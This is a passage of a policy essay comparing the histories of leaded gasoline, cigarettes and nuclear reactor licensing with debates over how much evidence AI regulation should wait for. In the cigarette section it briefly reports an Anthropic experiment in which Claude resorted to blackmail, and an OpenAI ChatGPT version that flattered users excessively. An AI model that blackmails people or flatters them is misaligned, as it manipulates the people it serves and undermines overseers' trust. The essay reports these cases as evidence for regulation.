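| Chauffeurs whose cars used unleaded gasoline | 36 |
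| Garage and filling station workers who handled leaded gasoline | 57 |
| Garage and filling station workers who handled unleaded gasoline | 21 |
| Workers in two factories with heavy lead dust | 61 |

This was a sensible way to look for large, rapid effects. If ordinary use of leaded gasoline quickly made men ill, the chauffeurs and garage workers who used it should have looked sicker than those who did not. The factory workers showed the effects of serious exposure.

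The study was much too small to find rarer effects. If leaded gasoline had made one exposed man in a hundred visibly ill, the chance of finding no such man among the 134 who used it would still have been about one in four. If it had made one in a thousand ill, the chance would have been nearly nine in ten. One in a thousand of the country's roughly 115 million people would have been more than 100,000 people.

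Examining more men of the same kind would not have filled the study's other gaps. The investigators examined only working adults, so they could learn nothing about children. The men had used leaded gasoline for about two years, while lead accumulates in the bones over decades. A physical examination also cannot detect a slight reduction in intelligence. LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead* adds that no test for lead in the blood was yet available, and that the investigators did not treat widespread "stippling", or dark specks in the blood cells, as a warning. They had some reason to treat it as one, since a physician working for Ethyl had told the May conference that stippling was considered very good evidence of chronic lead poisoning.

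*The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926), a committee report by Howell, Chesley and colleagues, found "no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded gasoline, provided that states regulated it properly. The committee acknowledged that it had studied few people for a short time, and that wider use might create conditions very different from those it had seen. It warned that even the slight storage of lead it had observed might eventually cause poisoning or less obvious chronic disease, and it asked Congress to pay for continued research under the Surgeon General.

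The government did not carry out that research, and Ethyl resumed sales. Within a few years nearly all American gasoline contained lead. In 1959, the U.S. Public Health Service considered a proposal to raise the limit from three to four cubic centimeters of tetraethyl lead per gallon. To prepare, its advisers read the reports of 1925 and 1926, among other material.

### Kehoe's rule

The research passed to Robert Kehoe, the physician who had told the conference about stippling. General Motors had brought him in after the poisonings in Dayton. At the conference he promised that if anyone showed an actual hazard to the public, Ethyl would stop selling leaded gasoline "from that moment". Until then, he argued, nobody should discard such a useful product based on opinions. Under this rule, a product stays in use until someone shows that it is harmful. In a 1998 article, the environmental chemist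 Jerome Nriagu called it the "show me the data" paradigm.

For decades most of the data came from Kehoe, who ran an industry-funded laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. In 1928 he said that the industry, not the public, should pay for further studies. This arrangement gave the industry the main body of evidence that anyone would need to challenge it, so whoever demanded data under Kehoe's rule was likely to receive his. Other scientists could not easily catch up, because Kehoe had the equipment, the trained chemists and access to exposed workers. Aub's group had needed several months just to learn how to recover all the lead from a piece of bone.

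In his early experiments, Kehoe put leaded gasoline on the skin of some guinea pigs and left others untreated for comparison. He found about the same amount of lead in both groups' bodies, and worked out that lead dust from old cans stored in the same room had contaminated them all. He told the conference that the accident had spoiled the comparison, and moved the animals.

Kehoe then ran into a similar problem with people. For a comparison group, he went to Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had ever sold leaded gasoline, and recruited men through an employment agency. His staff asked each man about jobs that might have exposed him to lead. The first results showed lead in the urine and feces of men with no known exposure, and Kehoe said he was as surprised as anyone. Aub replied that normal people in New England had none. David Edsall of Harvard, who later served on the Surgeon General's committee,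 concluded that something must have gone wrong.

Kehoe's measurements were probably right, since Americans already took in lead from paint, water pipes and food. But he treated the amounts he found in ordinary people as natural. He argued that the body could get rid of the lead it normally absorbed, and that lead did no harm below a certain level. Finding lead in everyone shows only that everyone has been exposed to it. The men of Columbus were a contaminated comparison group, as the guinea pigs had been, and this time Kehoe could not fix the problem by moving them to a cleaner room.

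The geochemist Clair Patterson made a better comparison. He had learned to measure minute traces of lead while working out the age of the Earth, and had struggled to keep modern contamination out of his samples. In a 1965 paper, "Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man", he estimated that the typical American carried about a hundred times as much lead as people would get from natural sources alone. Critics could dispute this calculation, though later measurements of ancient skeletons supported it. It didn't prove that the typical American was ill, but it removed Kehoe's main reason for assuming good health.

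### From suspicion to a ban

The Clean Air Act of 1970 changed the burden of proof. It allowed the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The agency proposed limits on lead in February 1972, interpreting the law as not requiring irrefutable evidence of harm. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* describes how hard it was to find scientists who would publicly support the limits. Few had published studies that could help, probably because the industry had paid for most of the research for four decades.

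Lead also ruins catalytic converters, the devices that clean a car's exhaust. In a separate rule, described in Judge J. Skelly Wright's opinion on the oil companies' challenge, the agency barred leaded gasoline from cars with converters and required many filling stations to sell an unleaded grade. Leaded gasoline would therefore have declined as old cars wore out, even if no one had worried about its effect on health.

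Ethyl and other companies sued over the health limits. In early 1975 a panel of three federal appeals judges struck the limits down, two to one, partly because it found the evidence insufficient. *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (ELR) warned that the decision demanded "a high quantum of proof" and would impede public health regulation generally. The full court reheard the case and reversed the result, five to four, in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Wright, who had dissented on the panel, wrote the majority opinion, which recognized that agencies like the EPA must sometimes decide with conflicting evidence or almost none. The court read the law as allowing the EPA to assess a risk and, if it was significant, act before the harm occurred. Wilkey, who had written the panel's decision, dissented. The upheld limits would cut the average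 to 0.5 grams of lead per gallon by 1979.

Much of the strongest evidence was published after the court had ruled. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues published a study of schoolchildren in two Massachusetts towns. They collected baby teeth, which store lead, and compared children whose teeth had high levels of lead with those whose teeth had low levels. None of the children had obvious symptoms of lead poisoning, but those with more lead scored about four points lower on intelligence tests, and their teachers rated their classroom behavior worse. Critics questioned how well the researchers had allowed for differences between families, which is difficult in any study of this kind, but later studies elsewhere also found that lead harmed children's intelligence.

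The phase-out produced more evidence. In 1983 Joseph Annest and colleagues reported that average blood lead in Americans had fallen by about 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in lead used in gasoline. Kehoe had searched for people without exposure, whereas researchers could now measure blood lead as a whole population's exposure fell. This showed that gasoline had been a major source of the lead in people's bodies. The EPA sharply tightened its limit on lead in gasoline in the 1980s, and the ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect in January 1996.

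Every country has now stopped using lead in gasoline for cars. According to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, the additive impaired the intelligence of millions of children and caused premature deaths among millions of adults. The additive's first sellers lost little by comparison. General Motors and Standard Oil sold the Ethyl Corporation in 1962, three years before Patterson's paper.

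### How much evidence should AI regulation wait for?

The demand for proof of harm has returned in debates about AI. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) reports that many people argue there is too little proof of AI's dangers to justify alarm, and that precautionary rules would stifle innovation and block benefits.

There is a good case for waiting to regulate. Legislators who don't yet know how a technology causes harm may restrict the wrong thing, and companies that have paid to comply may then defend a useless rule because it keeps out competitors. Restrictions that delay a technology can also harm people, such as patients who would have benefited from a drug that AI helped to discover. Even the history of leaded gasoline gives this view some support. A city that banned lead in 1925 might have ended up with more benzol in its fuel, and the benzene in benzol causes leukemia. The city needed evidence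 about both lead and benzol to choose well.

But waiting makes sense only if somebody is collecting the evidence, and after 1926 almost nobody independent of the industry was. Hiscott therefore proposes rules that would produce evidence about AI. Developers would register their models, document risky behavior and monitor the effects, and institutes independent of the industry would study the risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) likewise argues that regulation should first aim to make AI's risks easier to identify and study. People who want to wait for evidence should find such rules easier to accept than limits on what companies may build. But the rules would still cost money, and a developer that fears what the evidence will show has a reason to resist them.

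The terms on which outsiders see the evidence also matter. METR's agreement with Anthropic was much better than the Bureau of Mines' agreement with Ethyl, because it let METR state its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had occurred. But the Bureau's first agreement was also better than its last, and Ethyl and General Motors got the terms changed in less than a year.

AI developers differ from Ethyl in ways that make waiting harder to defend. Tetraethyl lead was the same compound in 1996 as in 1923, so a ten-year study still applied to the product on sale. A developer may replace its best model within months, and ten years of research on the old model might be of little use in assessing its successor. Lead also did its damage slowly and could be measured in blood, bones and teeth. Regulators could reduce it in steps and watch the levels fall. An AI system might cause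 a catastrophe without a long period of measurable, lesser harm beforehand, and withdrawing the system might not reverse the damage.

Some other risks from AI are more like those of lead. If a model makes slightly biased decisions about loans or jobs, the harm may be too small to notice in any single case but large across a country. Researchers could measure it if someone had kept records of the decisions and was willing to share them.

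## Cigarettes, 1953 to 2006

By 1953 nearly half of American adults smoked, and scientists had good evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. Large studies published in 1950 in the United States and Britain had found many more heavy smokers among lung cancer patients than among other patients. In December 1953 Ernst Wynder and colleagues reported that they had painted cigarette tar on the backs of mice and that 44 percent developed cancer. No federal agency had clear power to take cigarettes off the market. Cigarette companies could stay in business as long as smokers kept buying, legislators did not restrict them and juries did not award damages against them.

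### The Frank Statement

That month the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. John Hill, who led the firm, had quit smoking about ten years earlier for his health. Brandt (2007) writes in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* that Hill and his staff considered attacking individual researchers or simply assuring the public that cigarettes were safe, but rejected both ideas as shortsighted. Hill also distrusted advertising, because everyone knows advertisers have something to sell. Scientists were seen as disinterested, so he wanted the industry to gain authority over the science.

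On January 4, 1954, the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". They ran the full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers and aimed to reach about 43 million people, according to *TIRC Announced*. The advertisement said there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer and added, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health."

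The companies then said they accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", which gave worried smokers a reason to keep buying while scientists argued. They also promised to cooperate closely with public health officials, who might then try to work with the industry before regulating it.

The other promises concerned research. In the advertisement, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (1954) offered money for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health." PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science* explains that this offer implied the existing studies were inadequate. The companies also promised to act through a joint group. They still competed for customers, and a company that advertised its own brand as less deadly would have admitted that the others were deadly. Finally, they promised to put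 a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity and national repute" in charge, advised by scientists with no stake in the industry. This would provide the credibility that Hill thought advertising could not.

The advertisement did not say what the companies would do if the research showed that smoking was harmful. Two months later a Philip Morris vice president, George Weissman, said his company would stop business immediately if it knew it was selling a harmful product. Robert Kehoe had made much the same promise about leaded gasoline. In both cases the industry paid for much of the research that might have shown its product was harmful.

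### How real research kept the question open

Hill & Knowlton ran the new committee from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building. In June 1954 the committee introduced its scientific director, the cancer researcher Clarence Cook Little, at a press conference. The Los Angeles Times (1994) quotes a memo in which the firm counted the coverage, including a report that went to 1,400 radio stations. The firm wrote that the committee now had "the basis needed for carrying on a long-range plan of public relations."

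The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, gave university scientists hundreds of millions of dollars over the following decades. Much of the money went to sound research on how tumors grow or on the roles of heredity and viruses in cancer. Far less went to research on the health effects of smoking. The industry's lawyers also chose some "special projects," often to support scientists who might testify for the companies.

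A grant could help the industry even if the scientist who received it was honest. Suppose a biologist used the money to study why some strains of mice develop more tumors than others, and published a careful paper. A spokesman could then cite the paper as evidence that cancer has many causes, and the grant as evidence that the industry was looking for them. Neither statement would be false, but the study could not have settled whether cigarettes cause cancer, because the biologist had not investigated that question. Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, argues that the industry's effort to create a scientific controversy depended on giving academic scientists conflicts of interest.

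In 1954 a scientist could still doubt in good faith that smoking caused lung cancer. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, suggested that the same genes might make people want to smoke and make them prone to the disease. He also advised the British tobacco industry, but the hypothesis was a serious one. Within a few years, such doubts became much harder to defend. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* quotes a 1957 study group, with members from the National Cancer Institute and the American Cancer Society, which found that the evidence established smoking as a cause "beyond a reasonable doubt." It also recounts how leading epidemiologists and statisticians answered the critics in detail two years later. They agreed that there was more to learn, but wrote that a rule against assessing the evidence until the last piece was in "would be a novel one for science."

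The industry went on disputing the link anyway. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson, which made Kool and Viceroy cigarettes, wrote a memo about how to answer the industry's critics. "Doubt is our product," he wrote, because it was the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The company could not claim that cigarettes were good for people, since "No information that we have supports such a claim," so he recommended claiming only that no harm had been proven.

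The companies gave less support to their own research when it threatened them. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a psychologist at Philip Morris, showed that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, a standard sign that a drug may be addictive. The company made him withdraw a paper that a journal had accepted, and in 1984 it closed his laboratory.

### Who found passive smoking harmless?

By then the dispute had spread to passive smoking, or breathing other people's smoke. This was a greater political threat to the companies, because they could not say that a waiter or a child had chosen the risk. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995. Thirty-nine of them, or 37 percent, concluded that passive smoking was not harmful.

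Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 found no harm, compared with ten of the other 75. Barnes and Bero then accounted for each review's quality, topic and year, and whether it was peer-reviewed. Only industry ties predicted a finding of no harm.

Reviewers with tobacco industry ties found no harm 94 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for other reviewers, which makes them about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* overstates this result by calling them 88 times more likely, because 88 is a ratio of odds. The odds ratio is also imprecise because only two reviews with industry ties found harm. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 16 to 477, though even the low end is a very strong association.

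Barnes and Bero could not show that money had changed anyone's mind. The industry may have looked for scientists who already doubted the danger, as Hill's staff had done in 1953. Either way, the industry would have misled the public by making a minority opinion look much more common than it was. Readers had little chance of noticing, because three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had paid for them and a review's quality did not predict its conclusion.

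### Filters and light cigarettes

The companies denied that anyone had proven cigarettes harmful, but they also sold cigarettes that seemed less harmful. In the early 1950s Lorillard advertised the filter on its Kent cigarettes as "the greatest health protection in cigarette history". The filter contained asbestos, which causes cancer. Filtered cigarettes grew from about 1 percent of the American market in 1950 to about half in 1960.

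Manufacturers later sold "light" and "low tar" brands, which did well on a test that the Federal Trade Commission adopted in 1967. A machine took a two-second, 35-milliliter puff once a minute, and technicians measured the tar and nicotine it collected. Manufacturers could lower the readings by making tiny holes around the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke.

People smoke differently from the machine. Smokers addicted to nicotine tend to puff harder or more often, or smoke more cigarettes, when they get less nicotine from each puff, which researchers call compensation. A smoker who takes 50-milliliter puffs twice a minute draws nearly three times as much smoke per minute as the machine. Many smokers also cover the holes with their lips or fingers, often without knowing the holes are there. The tar reading correctly measured what the machine inhaled but was a poor guide to what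 smokers would inhale.

The companies could fairly say that the test was the government's and that many public health experts had also hoped for a safer cigarette. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts that the National Cancer Institute invited industry representatives to help plan its work on a less hazardous cigarette, assuming they wanted to sell one. In 2001, however, the institute reviewed the evidence and found that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had not benefited public health. By then millions of people had switched to light cigarettes, including some who would otherwise have quit.

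### How warning labels protected the companies

In January 1964 the Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The Federal Trade Commission then planned to require packs and advertisements to warn that smoking was dangerous and could cause death from cancer. In 1965 Congress required a milder warning, on packs only: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." The same law stopped the commission from requiring any warning in advertisements until 1969.

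The label gave the companies a defense against smokers who sued. Their lawyers could tell a jury that the smoker had seen a warning on every pack, understood the danger, and smoked anyway. At the same time, the companies were still telling the public that nobody had proven smoking harmful.

Rose Cipollone, who smoked for about forty years and died of lung cancer, had sued three companies. In 1988 a jury found that one of them, Liggett, should have warned smokers before the labels appeared, but it held Cipollone 80 percent responsible, so her husband received nothing on that claim. The jury awarded him $400,000 because Liggett had broken promises in its advertising, but an appeals court overturned the award. The trial judge, Lee Sarokin, had called the industry's research council "nothing but a hoax created for public relations purposes", according to SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*.

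The case reached the Supreme Court, which ruled in 1992 on whether the federal labels also protected companies from state lawsuits. The Court held that the 1965 law gave no such protection, but that a 1969 law, which had strengthened the wording, barred smokers from arguing that later advertisements should have carried better warnings. Smokers could still sue over fraud and broken promises. Those claims were harder to prove without the companies' internal papers, and Cipollone's family soon dropped the case.

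### The documents, the settlement and the ruling

In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. A few weeks later Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received a box of Brown & Williamson documents that a paralegal had secretly copied. In one, from 1963, the company's top lawyer wrote that Brown & Williamson was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug."

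Lawsuits, especially in Minnesota, made millions more pages public. In November 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 states that had sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop advertising with billboards and cartoon characters. The settlement also closed three of the industry's bodies, including the Council for Tobacco Research, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. The companies immediately raised the price of a pack by 45 cents, so smokers paid a large part of the bill. Since the payments rise and fall with sales, the states gained a financial interest in people continuing to smoke.

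The federal government brought its own case in 1999 under a racketeering law that Congress had written with organized crime in mind. The companies argued that federal tobacco regulation ruled out the claims, but the court dismissed that defense, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Final Proposed Conclusions of Law* (2004). After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the companies in August 2006. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2016), she recalled making more than 4,000 findings of fact and finding "overwhelming evidence" of an illegal enterprise. In a passage that the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network quotes, she found that the companies had suppressed research, destroyed documents, manipulated nicotine to keep smokers addicted, and misled people about light cigarettes to discourage them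 from quitting.

Kessler's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order*, issued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, dealt mostly with what the companies could say. It prohibited "light", "low tar", "mild" and similar words, and required the companies to publish corrections on five subjects, including addiction and secondhand smoke. It also barred them from rebuilding their old research bodies and required them to keep internal documents online until September 2016. But an appeals court had already held that the racketeering law allowed only remedies against future violations, so Kessler could not take the companies' past profits or make them pay to help smokers quit.

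The companies appealed and lost on nearly everything in 2009, but they went on disputing the wording of the corrective statements. The statements did not appear in newspapers and on television until 2017, or in shops until 2023. When the companies had to stop calling cigarettes "light", they used colors instead, and Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold.

The companies kept their brands, most of their profits and the right to sell cigarettes. In 1999 Philip Morris acknowledged on its website that scientists overwhelmingly agreed that smoking causes lung cancer, and it went on selling cigarettes. Even so, the industry had probably depended on denying the danger for a few decades, while the companies acquired other protection. A similar admission in 1954 would have come before they had warning labels to cite in court or a settlement with the states, and when far more of their customers could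 still have been persuaded to quit. The companies did lose customers, as the share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 percent in 1965 to about 21 percent in 2006.

### Do AI developers resemble cigarette companies?

In a *60 Minutes* interview in November 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI companies had to talk about the dangers of their products or they could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers and kept quiet. He also said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making such decisions, and that nobody had elected him to make them (Fortune, 2025).

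Anthropic compares well with Philip Morris on the charge of hiding bad results. Philip Morris closed DeNoble's laboratory after an unwelcome experiment. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* describes how Anthropic's researchers went on national television and explained an experiment in which Claude resorted to blackmail. Some critics call this "safety theater" and say the warnings promote the company. Amodei replied that outsiders can already verify some of what the company says. That is true of experiments they can repeat on a public model, but less true of tests on unreleased models, where the company decides what to publish.

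Research funding is a closer parallel. In "The Grey Hoodie Project" (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared the tobacco industry with large technology companies. They looked at computer science professors at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from such companies. They argued that the money helps companies look responsible, influence which questions scientists ask, and find sympathetic academics.

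The Abdallas showed that the financial ties are common, but not that they change what researchers conclude. Testing that would require comparing the conclusions of AI researchers with and without industry ties, as Barnes and Bero did for passive smoking. Many of the ties also have an innocent reason, since AI research is expensive and the companies own much of the computing power. Even so, the history of the tobacco committee suggests that disclosure is not enough. A company can influence a field by choosing which questions to pay for, even if every grant is public and every paper is sound.

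Voluntary commitments also deserve some suspicion. A 1989 planning document written for a large British tobacco company showed that the industry knew its voluntary agreements on labels and marketing did not work, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. The industry promoted them anyway to head off binding rules and gain access to governments. Nobody has shown that AI developers signed the White House accord of September 2026 for those reasons, but their signatures alone are not evidence that the accord works.

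The comparison with cigarettes fits everyday harms better than catastrophic ones. Some teenagers use chatbots as companions, and in August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility. That October the company estimated that about 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

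OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the estimate, but the estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT makes such people better or worse off. Many of them may have been in distress before using it, and some may have found help there. To find out, independent researchers would have to follow similar people who use chatbots to different degrees, much as epidemiologists followed smokers and nonsmokers, and they would need data that the developers hold.

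Developers can also adjust how attractive their product is, as cigarette companies could with nicotine. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users so much that people complained, and the company withdrew it within days. That flattery was easy to see, but a slight change that kept lonely teenagers online longer would be much harder for outsiders to notice, and it could increase revenue. Chatbots, unlike cigarettes, have large benefits, so a regulator would have more reason to change the design or protect young users than to drive the product off the market.

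Researchers studying catastrophic risks from AI have no patients to count, so honest experts disagree about these risks far more than they disagreed about smoking by 1959. A developer that calls the evidence uncertain may therefore be right. Some developers also warn of such catastrophes themselves, which cigarette companies never did. If these developers mislead the public about the risks, they are more likely to overstate how well their safeguards would work than to deny that the danger exists.

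## Nuclear reactors in the United States before and after Three Mile Island

Until 1954 the federal government owned every nuclear reactor in the United States. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies build reactors if they obtained a license from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was also responsible for promoting the industry. Power companies therefore had to persuade a regulator that a reactor was safe before they could run it, a requirement that the makers of leaded gasoline and cigarettes never faced.

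### A license and a liability cap

A company needed a permit from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build a reactor and then a license to run it. Early designs differed so much that the AEC had no general standards for them. Its staff judged each design separately and got much of their information from the applicant. In 1956, the chairman of the AEC's safety advisory committee told Congress that the industry's good record could continue with careful design, skillful operation, adequate maintenance and "a good deal of luck."

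A licensed company still faced the cost of an accident. In 1954 Francis McCune of General Electric warned Congress that the damage could exceed the assets of any contractor or insurer. Insurance companies pooled their money and offered about $60 million of coverage per plant, four times the most they had ever offered another industry, but the power companies wanted more. The president of Consolidated Edison said his company would build its reactor but not fuel it until someone solved the insurance problem. In March 1957 McCune said that General Electric would stop work on a plant in Illinois if Congress did not act.

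The Price-Anderson Act became law in September 1957. Operators had to carry private insurance, the government would pay up to $500 million on top of it, and the companies were not liable for damages beyond the total. A congressional staff director had suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion; the figure was not based on any study of reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission had wanted the government's share to be unlimited, so that victims would be sure of full compensation.

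The industry thus needed the AEC to believe that a catastrophe was very unlikely and Congress to believe that one could be ruinous. These beliefs are compatible, since an insurer can refuse to cover a very unlikely loss that would bankrupt it, especially when nobody can say how unlikely it is. But Congressman Chet Holifield, who favored nuclear power and opposed the bill, thought the caution of the "hardheaded insurance companies" showed that the danger was greater than the industry admitted.

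While Congress was considering the Price-Anderson bill, the Atomic Energy Commission published WASH-740, a Brookhaven National Laboratory study of what a large reactor accident might do. WASH-740 considered a reactor 30 miles from a major city that released half of its radioactive fission products. It estimated that in the worst weather the accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause about $7 billion of property damage. Private insurance and the government money in the bill would together have covered 8 percent of the property damage.

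The Brookhaven researchers called the probability of such an accident "exceedingly low," but they had no way to calculate it. Some of the experts they asked refused to guess. Others gave figures ranging from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year, which the researchers warned had "no demonstrable basis in fact." The public therefore had an estimate of the damage without a credible estimate of how likely it was. Time magazine later wrote that WASH-740 had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any critic's argument. A 1965 update raised the possible deaths to 45,000, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, but the AEC did not release it until 1973.

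The Price-Anderson Act's liability cap remained essential to the industry. A memo in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 15323* (1974) advised the President that without the program, the threat of enormous claims would be "a major, if not fatal, obstacle" to building nuclear plants. Congress has renewed the act repeatedly, most recently until the end of 2065. Critics quoted by EBSCO call it a subsidy that the industry could not exist without.

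Since 1975 the operators have taken over most of the government's share. Each plant now carries $500 million of private insurance, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident at one plant costs more, every operator in the country, however well run, must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to more than $16 billion. Congress would have to approve any payment above that, as the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains.

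### Multiplying failure rates

In 1972 the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the odds of a major reactor accident, which WASH-740 had left open. The study took about 60 people three years and cost $4 million. Before they finished, Congress split up the AEC and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

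The study used probabilistic risk assessment, which uses the failure rates of a system's parts to calculate how often the whole system will fail badly. Engineers could not measure how often reactors of the type they were studying melt down, because none had done so. They did have records of how often pumps, pipes and valves fail.

An event tree starts with one failure and branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system works. Here is a branch with invented numbers:

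1. A large cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of running a reactor.
2. The emergency cooling fails one time in 100, and the reactor core melts. Multiplying the two gives one melted core in 100,000 years.
3. The building around the reactor fails to contain the radioactivity in one melt out of ten. That gives one large release in a million years.

A fault tree works backward from the failure of one system to its possible causes. Suppose the emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails one time in 10. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 100, the figure used above. Now suppose that one time in 20 a worker has left closed a valve that both pumps depend on. The emergency cooling then fails about six times in 100, and every result further along the branch is about six times as likely. Rasmussen's team tried to allow for such shared causes,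 but one is easy to miss in a plant with thousands of parts.

The team added up thousands of such paths and concluded that a core would melt about once in every 20,000 years of reactor operation. With 100 reactors, that meant one chance in 200 each year. Most meltdowns would probably kill nobody outside the plant. The team calculated that an accident killing 1,000 or more people was about as likely as a meteor killing that many.

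Experience alone could not have supported such a low figure. The United States then had about 200 reactor-years of commercial experience with these reactors and no melted cores. That record would be unsurprising even if cores melted once every 100 reactor-years on average. The estimate therefore depended on the team having found the important ways a reactor could fail. The team acknowledged that it could not prove this, but thought it was unlikely to have missed an accident that would significantly change the result.

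In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, L. Manning Muntzing, the director of the regulatory staff, reported the staff's comments on a draft of the study. They substantially agreed that the risk was very low but found some of the estimates of harm optimistic. Outside critics were harsher, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The Lewis group reported in September 1978 that the method was sound but that the study team had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the group could not determine whether the estimates were too high or too low.

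In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted these findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the absolute risk figures "should not be used uncritically" in regulation or public policy, as it later told a correspondent. It also had its staff send the Lewis report to everyone known to have received the original study, according to Chilk (1979), in *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*.

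In the *NRC Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report* (1979), the commission still supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment. This was reasonable, because a calculation can show which failures matter most even if its estimate of the total risk is wrong. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that had preoccupied regulators.

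But the retreat left the commission without a simple explanation of why it considered reactors safe enough to license. Four days later one commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, urged his colleagues to publish a brief statement of the basis for their licenses, "which we should have done long since" (*Commission Statement on the Reactor Safety Study*). The Carter administration was trying to speed up the approval of new plants at the time (The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, *Nuclear Reactors*).

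Plant owners later made their own risk calculations. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, complained that the regulator required these calculations but set no minimum standards for them. The regulator began endorsing such standards in 2004. The US General Accounting Office aptly described the calculations as "statements of uncertainty" in *Strategy Needed to Develop A Risk-Informed Safety Approach*.

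### Was one in 20,000 right?

The world's power reactors have run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years. Five have had severe meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, or five times the rate in the 1975 study. If the study's rate had been correct for all these reactors, and accidents were independent, the chance of five or more meltdowns would have been about 0.4 percent.

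This comparison is unfair to Rasmussen's team. The team analyzed American water-cooled reactors, modeled on one plant in Virginia and the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Chernobyl had a very different design. Also, a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. If they count as one accident, the chance of three or more accidents in that time rises to 8 percent. The United States has had one severe meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. If the team's estimate was exactly right, the chance of at least one would have been about one in five.

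The comparison is also too favorable because it leaves out partial meltdowns. In 1966 some of the fuel melted in an experimental power reactor between Detroit and Toledo. The AEC had approved its construction ten years earlier, although its own safety advisers had said they lacked the information to be sure it could run safely there. Reactors in France and Switzerland had partial meltdowns too. The comparison also combines old and new reactors, which hides any improvement. The 1975 estimate was probably too low for the world as a whole, but the record is too short to show that it was wrong for the plants it covered.

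### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on March 28, 1979, ten weeks after the commission's statement, pumps that helped cool the second reactor at Three Mile Island stopped. The reactor shut itself down, but its fuel kept producing heat. Workers had left valves closed on both lines of the backup water supply, but operators discovered this within eight minutes. The more serious problem was a relief valve that had opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it was closed. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators misread their instruments as showing too much water in the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling that would have saved it.

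About half of the reactor core at Three Mile Island melted. The containment building held, little radioactivity escaped, and researchers have found no clear effect on the health of people nearby. But the owner lost a new reactor, and the cleanup cost about $1 billion.

The industry had a warning in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, urged the company to give operators clearer instructions, but it did not do so before the Three Mile Island accident.

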